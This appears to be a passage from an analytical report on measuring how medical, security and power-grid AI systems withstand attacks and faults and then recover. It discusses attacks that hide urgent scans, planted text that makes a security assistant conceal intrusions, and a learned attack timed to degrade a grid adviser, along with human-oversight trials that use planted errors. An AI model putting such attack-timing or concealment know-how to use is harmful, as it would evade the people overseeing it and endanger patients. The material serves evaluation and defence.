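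To test oversight, researchers would also need to plant rare errors. In radiology, they could insert archived scans with known outcomes into the normal reading list, so that no current patient's care depended on the answer. Perhaps one recommendation in 200 would be wrong. Some errors would resemble ordinary model mistakes, and others would come from an attack designed to convince radiologists. The radiologists would know that the trial included planted errors but not when to expect them, which might make them more careful than usual. The trial would therefore probably overstate how many errors they normally catch.

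Such a trial would have to be large. If radiologists caught 50% of planted errors in the first month and 40% in the sixth, researchers would need about 385 planted errors in each of those two months to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. With one error per 200 scans and each radiologist reading 50 scans a day, that would take roughly 75 radiologists, or more if some are consistently better than others. Researchers would also have to count how often radiologists rejected sound advice, because someone who rejected all advice would catch every planted error.

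A similar trial for security analysts could replay recorded intrusions among ordinary alerts and alter some of the assistant's summaries to hide the intrusions. Banstola and colleagues considered controlled experiments infeasible at their site, where they wanted to keep the analysts' trust and disrupt their work as little as possible. A separate queue of replayed alerts would avoid interfering with live investigations, but analysts might treat it as an exercise. To test analysts under normal time pressure, a team would have to mix replayed alerts into the live queue and have a supervisor ready to stop anyone from disconnecting a working computer.

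## Measuring the harm to decisions

Supporters of the four views tend to count different things. Researchers who want the model to resist attack count the answers that stay correct when it is attacked. Engineers who build safeguards around the model count the wrong outputs that cause harm. People who rely on the professional count wrong decisions, and those who put ordinary faults first count injuries. A defence can improve one figure and worsen another, so a hospital that compares two products on a single figure may choose the more dangerous product.

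### What attack figures leave out

The attack success rate is the share of cases the model originally got right that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all cases that the model still gets right under attack. If both figures come from the same attack:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

*RobustBlack* (2024) uses the attack success rate because robust accuracy also reflects mistakes the model makes without an attack. But a low success rate can make a poor model look robust. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) attacked several networks trained on small everyday photographs. The attack success rate was 41.3% for one adversarially trained network, which had a robust accuracy of 49.4%. The rate was only 14.8% for another network, trained to give provable guarantees, but that network classified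 just 35.9% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 35.9%.

Both figures also depend on which cases the tester attacks. In the 1,000-scan example from the first section, the model finds 45 of 50 urgent scans and raises 38 false alarms. An attack that hides 20 urgent scans or adds 20 false alarms changes 20 of the 957 correct answers, a success rate of 2.1%. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) instead attacks only the cases that matter most, such as phishing links or intensive care patients who died, and only those the model originally got right. Under that rule, hiding 20 urgent scans leaves 25 of 45 correct, a robust accuracy of 56%, and the added false alarms aren't counted because they come from non-urgent scans.

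The same paper counts an attempt as correctly classified if the altered record breaks the rules of its field. Suppose an attacker alters 100 files, 60 stop working, and 30 of the other 40 fool the detector. Robust accuracy is 70% under this rule, but 25% if only the working files are counted.

Either figure applies only to the attack that produced it, as the broken defences described earlier showed. Calculating the true robust accuracy is generally intractable, according to *RobustBlack*. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that ranking models by their results under attack might not give their true order, because a new attack may hurt one model more than another.

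An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on a language model. The first had a success rate of 89% with 392 attempts at each task, and the second had a rate of 31% with one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

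Attacks on language models are even harder to count because another model often judges whether they succeeded. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors differ between the two systems. The same problem could affect tests of whether planted text makes an assistant hide intrusions.

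### Net benefit

Net benefit gives missed cases and false alarms different weights:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of cases, a true positive is an urgent scan that the model flags, and a false positive is a false alarm. The threshold t is the risk at which a doctor would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so t/(1 − t) is 1/9, meaning the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

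For the 1,000 scans without an attack, net benefit is 0.045 − 0.038/9, or 0.041. This is as good as finding 41 urgent scans with no false alarms. In the table, the flagged scans stay the same and only t changes.

| Situation | Accuracy | Net benefit, t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7% | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Attack hides 20 urgent scans | 93.7% | 0.023 | 0.021 | Just below 0 |
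| Attack adds 20 false alarms | 93.7% | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| Fault lowers every score | 95.7% | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Model flags nothing | 95.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the hiding attack removes about half of the net benefit and the false-alarm attack removes about a twentieth, although accuracy is the same under both. At this threshold, adding 180 false alarms would do as much harm as hiding 20 urgent scans. The fault that left accuracy unchanged is also visible in net benefit.

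In this example, accuracy equals 0.95, the share of scans that are not urgent, plus the net benefit at t = 50%, where a miss and a false alarm count equally. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy is therefore ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 50%, perhaps without realising it.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) add that at most other thresholds, a model with wrong probabilities can have higher accuracy than one with correct probabilities. When they recalibrated a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant, its probabilities improved but its accuracy fell. The area under the curve (AUC) measures only how well a model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would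 be told it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to check when using a model is worse than treating no one. Net benefit is positive only if the share of flagged patients who have the condition exceeds t. Under the hiding attack, 25 of the 63 flagged scans (39.7%) are urgent, so net benefit falls just below zero at t = 40%.

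Net benefit is better suited to deciding on biopsies than to prioritizing scans in a queue, because one patient's biopsy rarely delays another's. If the model flagged all 1,000 scans and the threshold probability t were 2%, net benefit would be 0.031, even though radiologists would again be reading scans in order of arrival. In some fields, developers also seldom report net benefit. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, describes such analysis as the exception.

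### Delay and workload

A hospital can measure the harm to a queue by how long urgent patients wait. In the earlier example, 1,000 scans are waiting and are read at 100 an hour, with the flagged ones first. The average wait for an urgent scan is 55 minutes without an attack, 61 minutes if an attacker adds 20 false alarms, and 169 minutes if an attacker hides 20 urgent scans.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, measured delays at one academic hospital before and after it installed software that moves scans with suspected lung clots up the queue. For patients who had clots, the average time from scan to first report during working hours fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, the change from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes was not significant. The queue might explain the difference, because a new scan arrived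 about every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise. The software's accuracy probably doesn't explain it, since the software was the same at all hours.

The longest waits fell the most. Before the software was introduced, one in 40 of these patients waited more than 425 minutes during working hours, and afterwards one in 40 waited more than 199 minutes. A hospital that tracked only the average could miss an attack that delayed a few patients by hours. Hospitals would also need accurate records of when each scan was completed. Thompson and colleagues had to exclude 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the completion time staff had typed in was later than the time of the report.

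Workload figures for security teams vary so much that each team has to measure its own. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a vendor's 2023 figures, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 a day and notes that no standard benchmark exists. An attacker who added 1,000 alerts in a day would increase the first workload by about 22% and multiply the second by about 11.

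The number of alerts also doesn't measure how well people handle them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines a measure for this, the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of a shift. But it cites one site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, so tired analysts there could dismiss every alert and still be about 99.99% accurate.

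### Who is harmed, and how badly

In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues simulated radiology queues with several triage models, each designed to detect one disease. In their brain-imaging examples, the models cut waits for patients with the targeted diseases but could substantially delay patients with other urgent conditions.

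An attacker could use false alarms to delay other patients' diagnoses. If each scan takes five minutes to read, 20 false alarms for blocked arteries would delay a patient with an unflagged brain bleed by up to 100 minutes. The artery model's net benefit would barely change, because it does not count the delay to that patient. To detect such delays, a hospital would have to record waits for each condition, including those that no model covers.

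Net benefit also counts every missed case equally. An attack that hid 20 strokes would score the same as one that hid 20 hairline fractures. Evaluators could weight each miss by its likely consequences, but a few deaths might still barely change an average over thousands of minor delays, so they should report the most severe errors separately.

Rare errors are also hard to find by random testing. If a model makes a potentially fatal error once in 10,000 cases, a test on 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of finding none. Jung and Szyller searched for weak cases deliberately. They gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones that were probably easy to push across a decision boundary. After training, they looked for a small change that would make the network output the original label.

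In one adversarially trained network, this attack restored the correct answer on 91.1% of the planted images whose wrong labels the network had learned. An ordinary attack, which turns correct answers into wrong ones, succeeded on 36.8% of normal images, but the two rates measure different things. Nor do they show that 91% of any real group of images is vulnerable. The comparison between training methods is more useful, because three methods with robust accuracies within three points of one another had rates on planted images ranging from 64.3% to 91.1%.

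Jung and Szyller also report the size of the change needed separately from the number of images it worked on. A hospital could likewise measure how badly an attack harms patients separately from how many patients it harms.

### Counting what people do with the advice

The net benefit figures above assume that staff act on every flag and on nothing else. To measure the person and the model together, evaluators can apply the same formula to the final decisions. Suppose an attacker hides 20 urgent scans, but radiologists read eight of them early because the referring doctors phoned. Net benefit at t = 10% is then 0.029 instead of 0.021.

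Suppose that the 20 extra false alarms in the other attack annoy staff so much that they ignore a third of all flags. They then act on 30 of the 45 correct flags and about 39 of the 58 false ones, and net benefit falls from 0.039 to 0.026, so the attack that looked much milder now does more harm. Barrit and colleagues' count of harmful decisions, described in the previous section, is also a joint measure, though it does not weigh those decisions against needless treatment.

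Even correct predictions can lead to worse care. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withhold treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct even though treatment might have saved the patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that evaluators should assess treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as predictive accuracy.

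### An attack on credit and fraud models

A December 2025 study shows how differently the same attack can affect several measures. It used credit-scoring and fraud-detection data, mainly with a small neural network. The simulated attacker had full access and could make small, plausible changes to each record. The table gives results for a ten-step gradient-based attack.

| Measure | Before attack | Under attack |
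|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded | 37,376 | 38,141 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | 53,814 | 54,192 |

Calibration error rose by 78% and expected loss by 5%, but the two measures of extreme losses rose by only 2% and 0.7%. A bank that monitored only extreme losses would barely have noticed the attack. The loss formula multiplies each borrower's probability of default by the amount at risk and the share of it the bank would lose. If those probabilities came from the model, the loss figures measure how far the attack distorted the bank's estimates, not how much money the bank lost.

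Explanations seem to have changed before the AUC dropped sharply. The SHAP importance of each input shifted under attack, and in many cases a language model's ratings of the plausibility and consistency of written explanations fell before the drop. This is only weak support for using explanations as an early warning, because the ratings depend on a second model with its own errors, and the AUC had already fallen to about 0.71 when the attack was a fifth of its main size.

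The defence, adversarial training, also looked more effective when judged by calibration error than by AUC. It reduced calibration error under attack to about 0.03, lower than the original model's on unaltered data. But it raised the AUC under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack.

### Who sets the weights

The study also shows how easily weights can go wrong, because its formula for the best decision threshold swaps the two costs. If missing a default costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%, but the formula gives 90%. The error probably doesn't affect the results, because the study searched directly for the threshold with the lowest cost.

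In medicine, the weights depend partly on the patient. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a patient with young children would accept a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries suggested risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for more extensive surgery on an ovarian tumour. At 5%, a doctor accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer found, and at 40%, up to 1.5.

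Security teams must estimate the harm of an attack without a patient to ask. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that this harm depends on the setting and the attacker. If an investigation costs $50 and a missed intrusion costs $50,000 on average, a team should investigate when the probability of an intrusion is above about 0.1%. But if that average combines many harmless intrusions with one that bankrupts the company, managers might reasonably choose a lower threshold.

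Anyone who can choose the threshold can also choose one that favours a particular product. Suppose that under attack, defence A finds 35 of the 50 urgent scans with 60 false alarms, and defence B finds 30 with 20 false alarms. A has the higher net benefit at thresholds below about 11%, and B has the higher net benefit above that, so each vendor could publish an accurate figure that makes its own product look better.

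### The case for robust accuracy

Robust accuracy leaves less room for this because it always gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. Few doctors would choose that weighting, but it is the same for every model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robust accuracy as a standard measure for comparing network designs and training methods. It also warns that the result is sensitive to the attack's settings, so a developer can still get a better score by testing with a weak attack. AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks described earlier, makes this harder. Its designers, quoted in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), call it "parameter-free" and "user-independent".

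Simple measures can also show when a field has made little progress. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that limiting how much an attacker could change an image gave researchers a well-defined problem for comparing methods, and that it remains largely unsolved after a decade. Attacks on language models have no such limits, and researchers often disagree about what counts as success. Newer models may resist typical attacks better, but Rando and colleagues think resistance to the worst ones has barely improved.

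These arguments support using robust accuracy to compare models from different laboratories. They are much weaker when a hospital is deciding whether to use a model, because robust accuracy weights all errors equally. The hospital can prevent most manipulation of net benefit by fixing a range of thresholds before anyone sees the results and publishing the counts behind them. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 heart study, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds from 5% to 30%. A similar table for attacked data would let doctors with different priorities apply their own weights.

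## Measuring how a system absorbs a failure and recovers

The measures in the previous section describe a batch of cases, so they leave out how long a failure lasts. NIST's definition of resilience requires a system to return to normal function, and to measure whether it does, evaluators have to record performance before, during and after the failure.

### The performance curve

Engineers usually plot these records as a curve. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the method to Bruneau and colleagues, who studied earthquakes and in 2003 plotted Q(t), the quality of service that infrastructure provides at time t. A sudden drop followed by steady repair leaves a triangular notch in the curve, and they measured the loss of resilience by the notch's area. Later researchers often drew a trapezoid instead, because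 a damaged system may stay at its lowest level for a while before repairs take effect. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" over the more common "resilience curve", since the vertical axis usually shows performance.

For a hospital alert, performance could be the share of urgent patients that the alert catches. The depth of the drop is the difference between the normal share and the lowest one. The time to notice runs from the start of the failure until someone recognises it, and the time to restore runs from the start until performance is back to normal. The area lost combines depth and time:

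area lost = ∫ (Q₀ − Q(t)) dt

Here Q₀ is the normal level. If performance changes in steps, the area is each drop multiplied by its duration, added together.

Suppose an alert normally catches 90% of urgent patients. In one failure, it catches 50% for 24 hours, until staff notice and switch to a fallback that catches 75%. Engineers repair the alert 24 hours after the switch. The area lost is 0.40 × 24 + 0.15 × 24, or 13.2 performance-hours. In another failure, the alert catches 70% for a week before anyone notices, and engineers then repair it at once. The last row of the table assumes that 10 urgent patients arrive each day, evenly spread.

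| | Noticed after a day | Unnoticed for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 40 points | 20 points |
| Time to notice | 24 hours | 168 hours |
| Time to restore | 48 hours | 168 hours |
| Area lost | 13.2 performance-hours | 33.6 performance-hours |
| Extra urgent patients missed | 5.5 | 14 |

The shallower failure does about two and a half times as much harm as the deeper one. If staff had noticed it after a day, it would have harmed only two patients.

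Other fields also translate the area into something people care about. According to *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events* (2023), the area for a power grid can represent the hours that customers spend without electricity. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) informally calls it "aggregate harm". For a hospital, the area measures harm only if patients arrive at a steady rate. If eight of the ten urgent patients arrive during the day, a 12-hour drop of 40 points has the same area by day or by night, but the system misses an average of 3.2 more patients by day and 0.8 more by night.

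### What a single number leaves out

*Causal resilience curves* (2023) sorts measures of the curve into magnitude, duration, area and rate of change. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) explains that the depth of the drop indicates how well a system absorbed the disruption and the slope of the recovery how fast it recovered. The area combines the two, so very different failures can have equal areas. A total outage of 14 hours and 40 minutes would also lose 13.2 performance-hours, but staff would notice it far sooner than a partial one.

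*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a free tool that calculates many of these measures from a record of performance. One is the time that performance stays below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80%, the first failure in the table lasts 48 hours and the second lasts 168. With a minimum of 60%, the first lasts 24 hours and the second doesn't count as a failure.

Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) point out in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* that every measure that compares stages of the curve also depends on where analysts place the boundaries between them. If the hospital in the first column closes the incident once the fallback is working, it records a loss of 9.6 performance-hours instead of 13.2. If the hospital in the second column dates the failure from the moment someone noticed it, it records no loss.

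An incomplete recovery is also easy to overlook. Suppose the first alert settles at 88% after the repair, two points below its old level. Koenig and colleagues' tool includes a measure called adaptive capacity, the new steady level divided by the old one, which would be 98%. Another measure, recovery ability, is the share of the drop that the system regained, which would be 95%. Both scores are high, but over the next 30 days the two-point shortfall would add another 14.4 performance-hours of loss, more than the original failure caused.

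Strzoda and colleagues trained models to find the boundaries between stages automatically. On simulated wireless networks, the best models' estimates of overall resilience were off by less than 1% on average. On a simulated airport, which was not in their training data, the average error was 1.65% for one measure and 9.56% for the other. The wireless networks always returned to their earlier level, so the researchers treated the period after recovery as the same stage as the period before the failure. A hospital would have to check separately whether its system had fully recovered.

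The more elaborate measures can mislead. Koenig and colleagues applied their tool to four models that identify gases in a pipeline from sensors that degrade over time. The highest score for "antifragility", a measure of whether a system's resilience improves from one disruption to the next, went to a model that was never retrained and whose accuracy stayed below 80%. Changing the method of detecting dips in performance also changed the scores. For one of the other models, the new method found only one dip, too few to calculate a score.

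The curve also leaves out the effort that recovery takes. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods of controlling a simulated household robot. Two completed 56.3% and 55.8% of their tasks, but one had 4.8 times the other's recovery cost, which measures the extra planning, movement and risk after something goes wrong, relative to the work that remained. In a hospital, the equivalent might be the hours nurses spend checking patients by hand while an alert is down.

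### An adviser for power-grid operators

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measured both robustness and recovery for a learned decision support model. The model recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines, such as reconnecting a line or changing a generator's output, and a human operator decides. But in the experiment, the model acted directly on a small simulated grid. The results are averages over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days each (8,064 five-minute steps).

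The researchers corrupted the measurements that the model received but not the grid itself. They used three kinds of disturbance:

- Random faults imitated failing sensors. At each step there was a fixed chance, from 20% to 100%, that a new fault would strike one measurement. A fifth of the faults set the value to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random error. Faults lasted 30 minutes on average.
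- A gradient attack changed measurements by up to 10% at every step, to make the model's best action look worse. The attacker had no inside access and estimated the gradient by nudging each measurement up and down.
- A learned attack discovered by trial and error when to strike and how. It could wait, replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or alter measurements by up to 10% to steer the model towards a chosen action.

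Under the random faults and the gradient attack, the model's reward (its score for running the grid well) and the time before the grid failed mostly stayed above 90% of normal. The learned attack cut both below 30%. This comparison with the gradient attack is uneven because the learned attack could make larger changes. But the random faults also set values to zero and did far less damage, which suggests that choosing when to attack and which measurement to change mattered a great deal.

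To measure recovery, Tjhay and colleagues first located the low point and the later high point of the reward:

h_min = the time of the lowest reward after the disturbance starts at h_p

h_max = the time of the highest reward after h_min

degradation time = h_min − h_p

restoration time = h_max − h_min

They calculated the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance by adding up the differences, giving the first and last points half weight. They also scored how similar the disturbed grid's state was to that of an undisturbed grid, and timed how long the two took to become similar again.

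| | Random faults | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and survival, compared with normal | Mostly above 90% | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6 to 34 | 2 | 53 |
| Largest drop in reward | 7.2 to 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Area per 1,000 steps | 47 to 146 | 10 | 109 |
| Restoration time, reward | 393 to 527 steps | 467 steps | 518 steps |
| Restoration time, grid state | 288 to 339 steps | 452 steps | 1,057 steps |

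Restoration time for reward makes the learned attack, which wrecked the grid, look about as harmful as the mildest random faults, which took 527 steps. Depth and area also understate its harm. The learned attack had the smallest maximum drop in reward, and its area was lower than that of random faults at two of the five fault rates.

The formulas probably explain much of this. Restoration time runs until the highest later reward, whether or not that reward is normal. A system that falls from 100 to 20 and climbs back only to 30 can have the same restoration time as one that falls to 90 and returns to 100. Even with no disturbance, a reward that fluctuated at random for 1,000 steps would give an average degradation time of about 500 steps and an average restoration time of about 250.

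Survival also affects which recovery times the averages include, because a run that ends in a blackout has no recovery to measure. Under the learned attack, runs lasted at most about 2,400 steps on average, with 0.38 dips in reward per 1,000 steps, so the average run contained fewer than one dip. Under the mildest random faults, the average run contained up to five. The recovery times for the learned attack are therefore based on few dips, and may mostly describe the ones the model survived.

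The last row distinguishes the cases better because the reward can recover while the grid remains in an unusual state. Under the learned attack, the grid took 1,057 steps, or about 3.7 days, to resemble an undisturbed grid again. The hospital equivalent might be an alert that works again while patients it missed are still waiting.

A better definition would count a system as recovered only when its performance returns to within a stated margin of normal and stays there for a stated time. Testers would count a run that ends in a blackout as one that never recovered. They should also say whether the attack had stopped. The disturbances in this experiment continued throughout each run, so the restoration times measure recovery during an attack, whereas a hospital usually wants to know how long recovery takes after engineers remove the cause.

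### The CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 hit hospitals across the United States at once, so researchers could compare their recoveries. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study in JAMA Network Open, used regular scans of hospitals' internet addresses and record systems and found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies.

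The study reports that 321 services (58.1%) were back within 6 hours and 43 (7.8%) were down for more than 48. These percentages imply a base of about 550 services, so the study evidently did not time all 1,098. The 43 slowest services together lost at least 2,064 hours of service, while the 321 fastest lost at most 1,926. A median recovery time would not show how much of the downtime came from the slowest services.

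The study reported a median of 5.1 hours for a group of 52 health care organisations whose record systems stopped responding. This figure is approximate because the scans ran only every 2.5 hours. A failed scan strongly suggests, but does not prove, that staff could not use a system. The researchers had no data on what happened to patients.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed timeline for ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina.

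| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:09 am | CrowdStrike releases the faulty update |
| 1:27 am | CrowdStrike corrects the update |
| 1:30 am | First reports of crashed computers |
| 3:40 am | The executive on call learns of the problem |
| 5:30 am | The system-wide command centre opens |
| 8:18 am the next day | The main hospital closes its command centre |

ECU Health took 81 minutes to notice the failure and another 130 to tell the executive on call, a delay that Dennis and colleagues call a missed opportunity. CrowdStrike had corrected the update before the first report arrived, but the correction did not restore the computers. ECU Health counted 8,647 crashes. A restart fixed most of the computers, but staff had to repair 729 devices by hand.

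It also helped that the outage happened to begin at night, when many of the servers that deliver the electronic health record were not in use and so escaped the crash. The record system stayed available throughout. Dennis and colleagues, who worked at ECU Health, report that care continued with minimal disruption, but their timeline covers computers and command centres, not clinical decisions.

Recovery from an attack may take much longer. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that switch to downtime procedures (manual routines for working without computers) after a successful cyberattack. One reason may be that a hospital must make sure the intruder is gone before it can trust its systems again.

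A crashed computer is also much easier to notice than a model that misses patients. Suppose the alert in the earlier example drops from catching 90% of urgent patients to 70%. With 10 urgent patients a day, average misses would rise from one a day to three, but three or more misses happen by chance on about 7% of normal days. An alarm that goes off after at least eight misses in 30 urgent patients would be triggered falsely in only 0.8% of normal three-day periods, and it would detect the drop in the first three days of the failure about 72% of the time.

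That calculation assumes the hospital learns within three days which patients were urgent, but for a missed tumour that could take months. A large hospital with 100 urgent patients a day could apply the same rule to about seven hours of data, so the time to notice a failure depends partly on the hospital's size and not only on the product.

### What standards and laws require

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. It defines properties such as stability, meaning that the output stays consistent when the input varies, and reachability, meaning whether a system can end up in a given state. Tjhay and colleagues object that the standard applies mainly to models that classify or predict values and includes no performance measures for these properties. The standard would help a vendor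 show that a sepsis score stays stable when a blood pressure reading shifts slightly, but it would not help show how soon a hospital would recover from a failed laboratory feed.

The EU's AI Act says high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Suppliers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. A fail-safe plan may safely interrupt a system when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside set limits, according to the Act's explanation on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as poisoning and evasion. They must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 does not require them to declare a recovery time.

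None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same dates as for the human-oversight duties described earlier. The main reasons stated in the regulation are that standards were late and national authorities were appointed late. Team-NB, an association of European bodies that certify medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements will apply directly to these devices. That could change, because a Commission proposal of December 2025 would, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, make device law the main framework.

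The postponement also affects products that go on sale before those dates. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant design change. A supplier might therefore hesitate to redesign a system to fix a weakness, although such repairs are part of resilience.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without measures or acceptable limits. They argue that a claim of robustness means little until the supplier states which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances it should withstand. A usable claim for a sepsis alert might be that it still catches at least 85% of urgent patients when the laboratory feed is missing. Tamponi and colleagues also reported that the only international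 robustness standard the EU had adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, gave just an overview of methods for neural networks. A third part of the series, then in development, was expected to add tests and measures.

The Act is vague partly on purpose, because the same article covers school grading, policing and medicine, and no single limit would suit them all. Tamponi and colleagues accept this and propose separate standards for each field, with a shared collection of tests that developers can add to. But their two questions don't cover time. The alert that catches 85% of patients when it has no laboratory data could keep doing so for an hour or for a month.

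National authorities are filling some of the gaps. The robustness guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has sections on redundancy, backup plans and the degradation of models that continue to learn. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance, including a voluntary template, on plans for monitoring products after sale.

The most relevant final guidance in the United States is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such a plan could shorten recovery if it covered, for example, retraining after a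 laboratory changes its equipment. But it deals with changes the manufacturer can foresee, and an attack may require others.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers their whole life cycle, is less settled. An FDA list of planned documents puts the final version on the B-list, its lower-priority tier. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) was still gathering views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

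### A test for comparing two products

Two vendors could each report a recovery time of six hours and mean different things by it. To compare their products, testers would need to define performance and recovery before the test. They might measure performance as the share of urgent patients whom staff treat in time, which reflects people's decisions as well as the model's answers. They might count a product as recovered once this share has stayed within two percentage points of normal for 24 hours, and as not recovered if that takes more than a week.

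Similar teams of staff would then use the two products on the same archived patient records, replayed at the rate the patients originally arrived. Testers would introduce the same disruptions for both teams without telling them when. These should include a missing laboratory feed, a type of sensor that always reads too low, and an attacker who can choose when to strike. The attacker is needed because random faults alone would have made the power-grid adviser look safe. Because the testers know when each disruption started, they can measure exactly how long it took to notice.

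Tests would also have to include undisturbed days, because otherwise a product that constantly warned of trouble would seem to detect failures very quickly. Each product would need many runs. If a product recovered in time in all of 10 independent runs, its true rate of failing to recover in time could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence range). After 30 successful runs, the limit would be about 10%.

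Suppose the test produces these invented results for a failed laboratory feed, with 10 urgent patients a day:

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients treated in time, normal | 92% | 90% |
| During the failure, before staff notice | 60% for 48 hours | 40% for 1 hour |
| After staff notice | 60% for 12 hours | 75% for 12 hours |
| Area lost | 19.2 performance-hours | 2.3 performance-hours |
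| Extra patients missed per failure | 8.0 | 1.0 |

Product Y's performance falls further than product X's when the feed fails, but Y warns staff that data are missing and has a usable fallback. Y misses about seven fewer urgent patients per failure. X misses 0.2 fewer per normal day, so it takes about 35 normal days to offset one failure. If the feed fails more often than about once every 35 days, the hospital should prefer Y. If it fails once a year, X misses about 300 urgent patients a year and Y about 366.

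The hospital therefore needs to know how often such failures happen as well as how each product recovers. Its maintenance records may give a reasonable estimate of how often a laboratory feed fails. But they are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker who learns that staff take two days to notice a failure in product X can cause that failure repeatedly.
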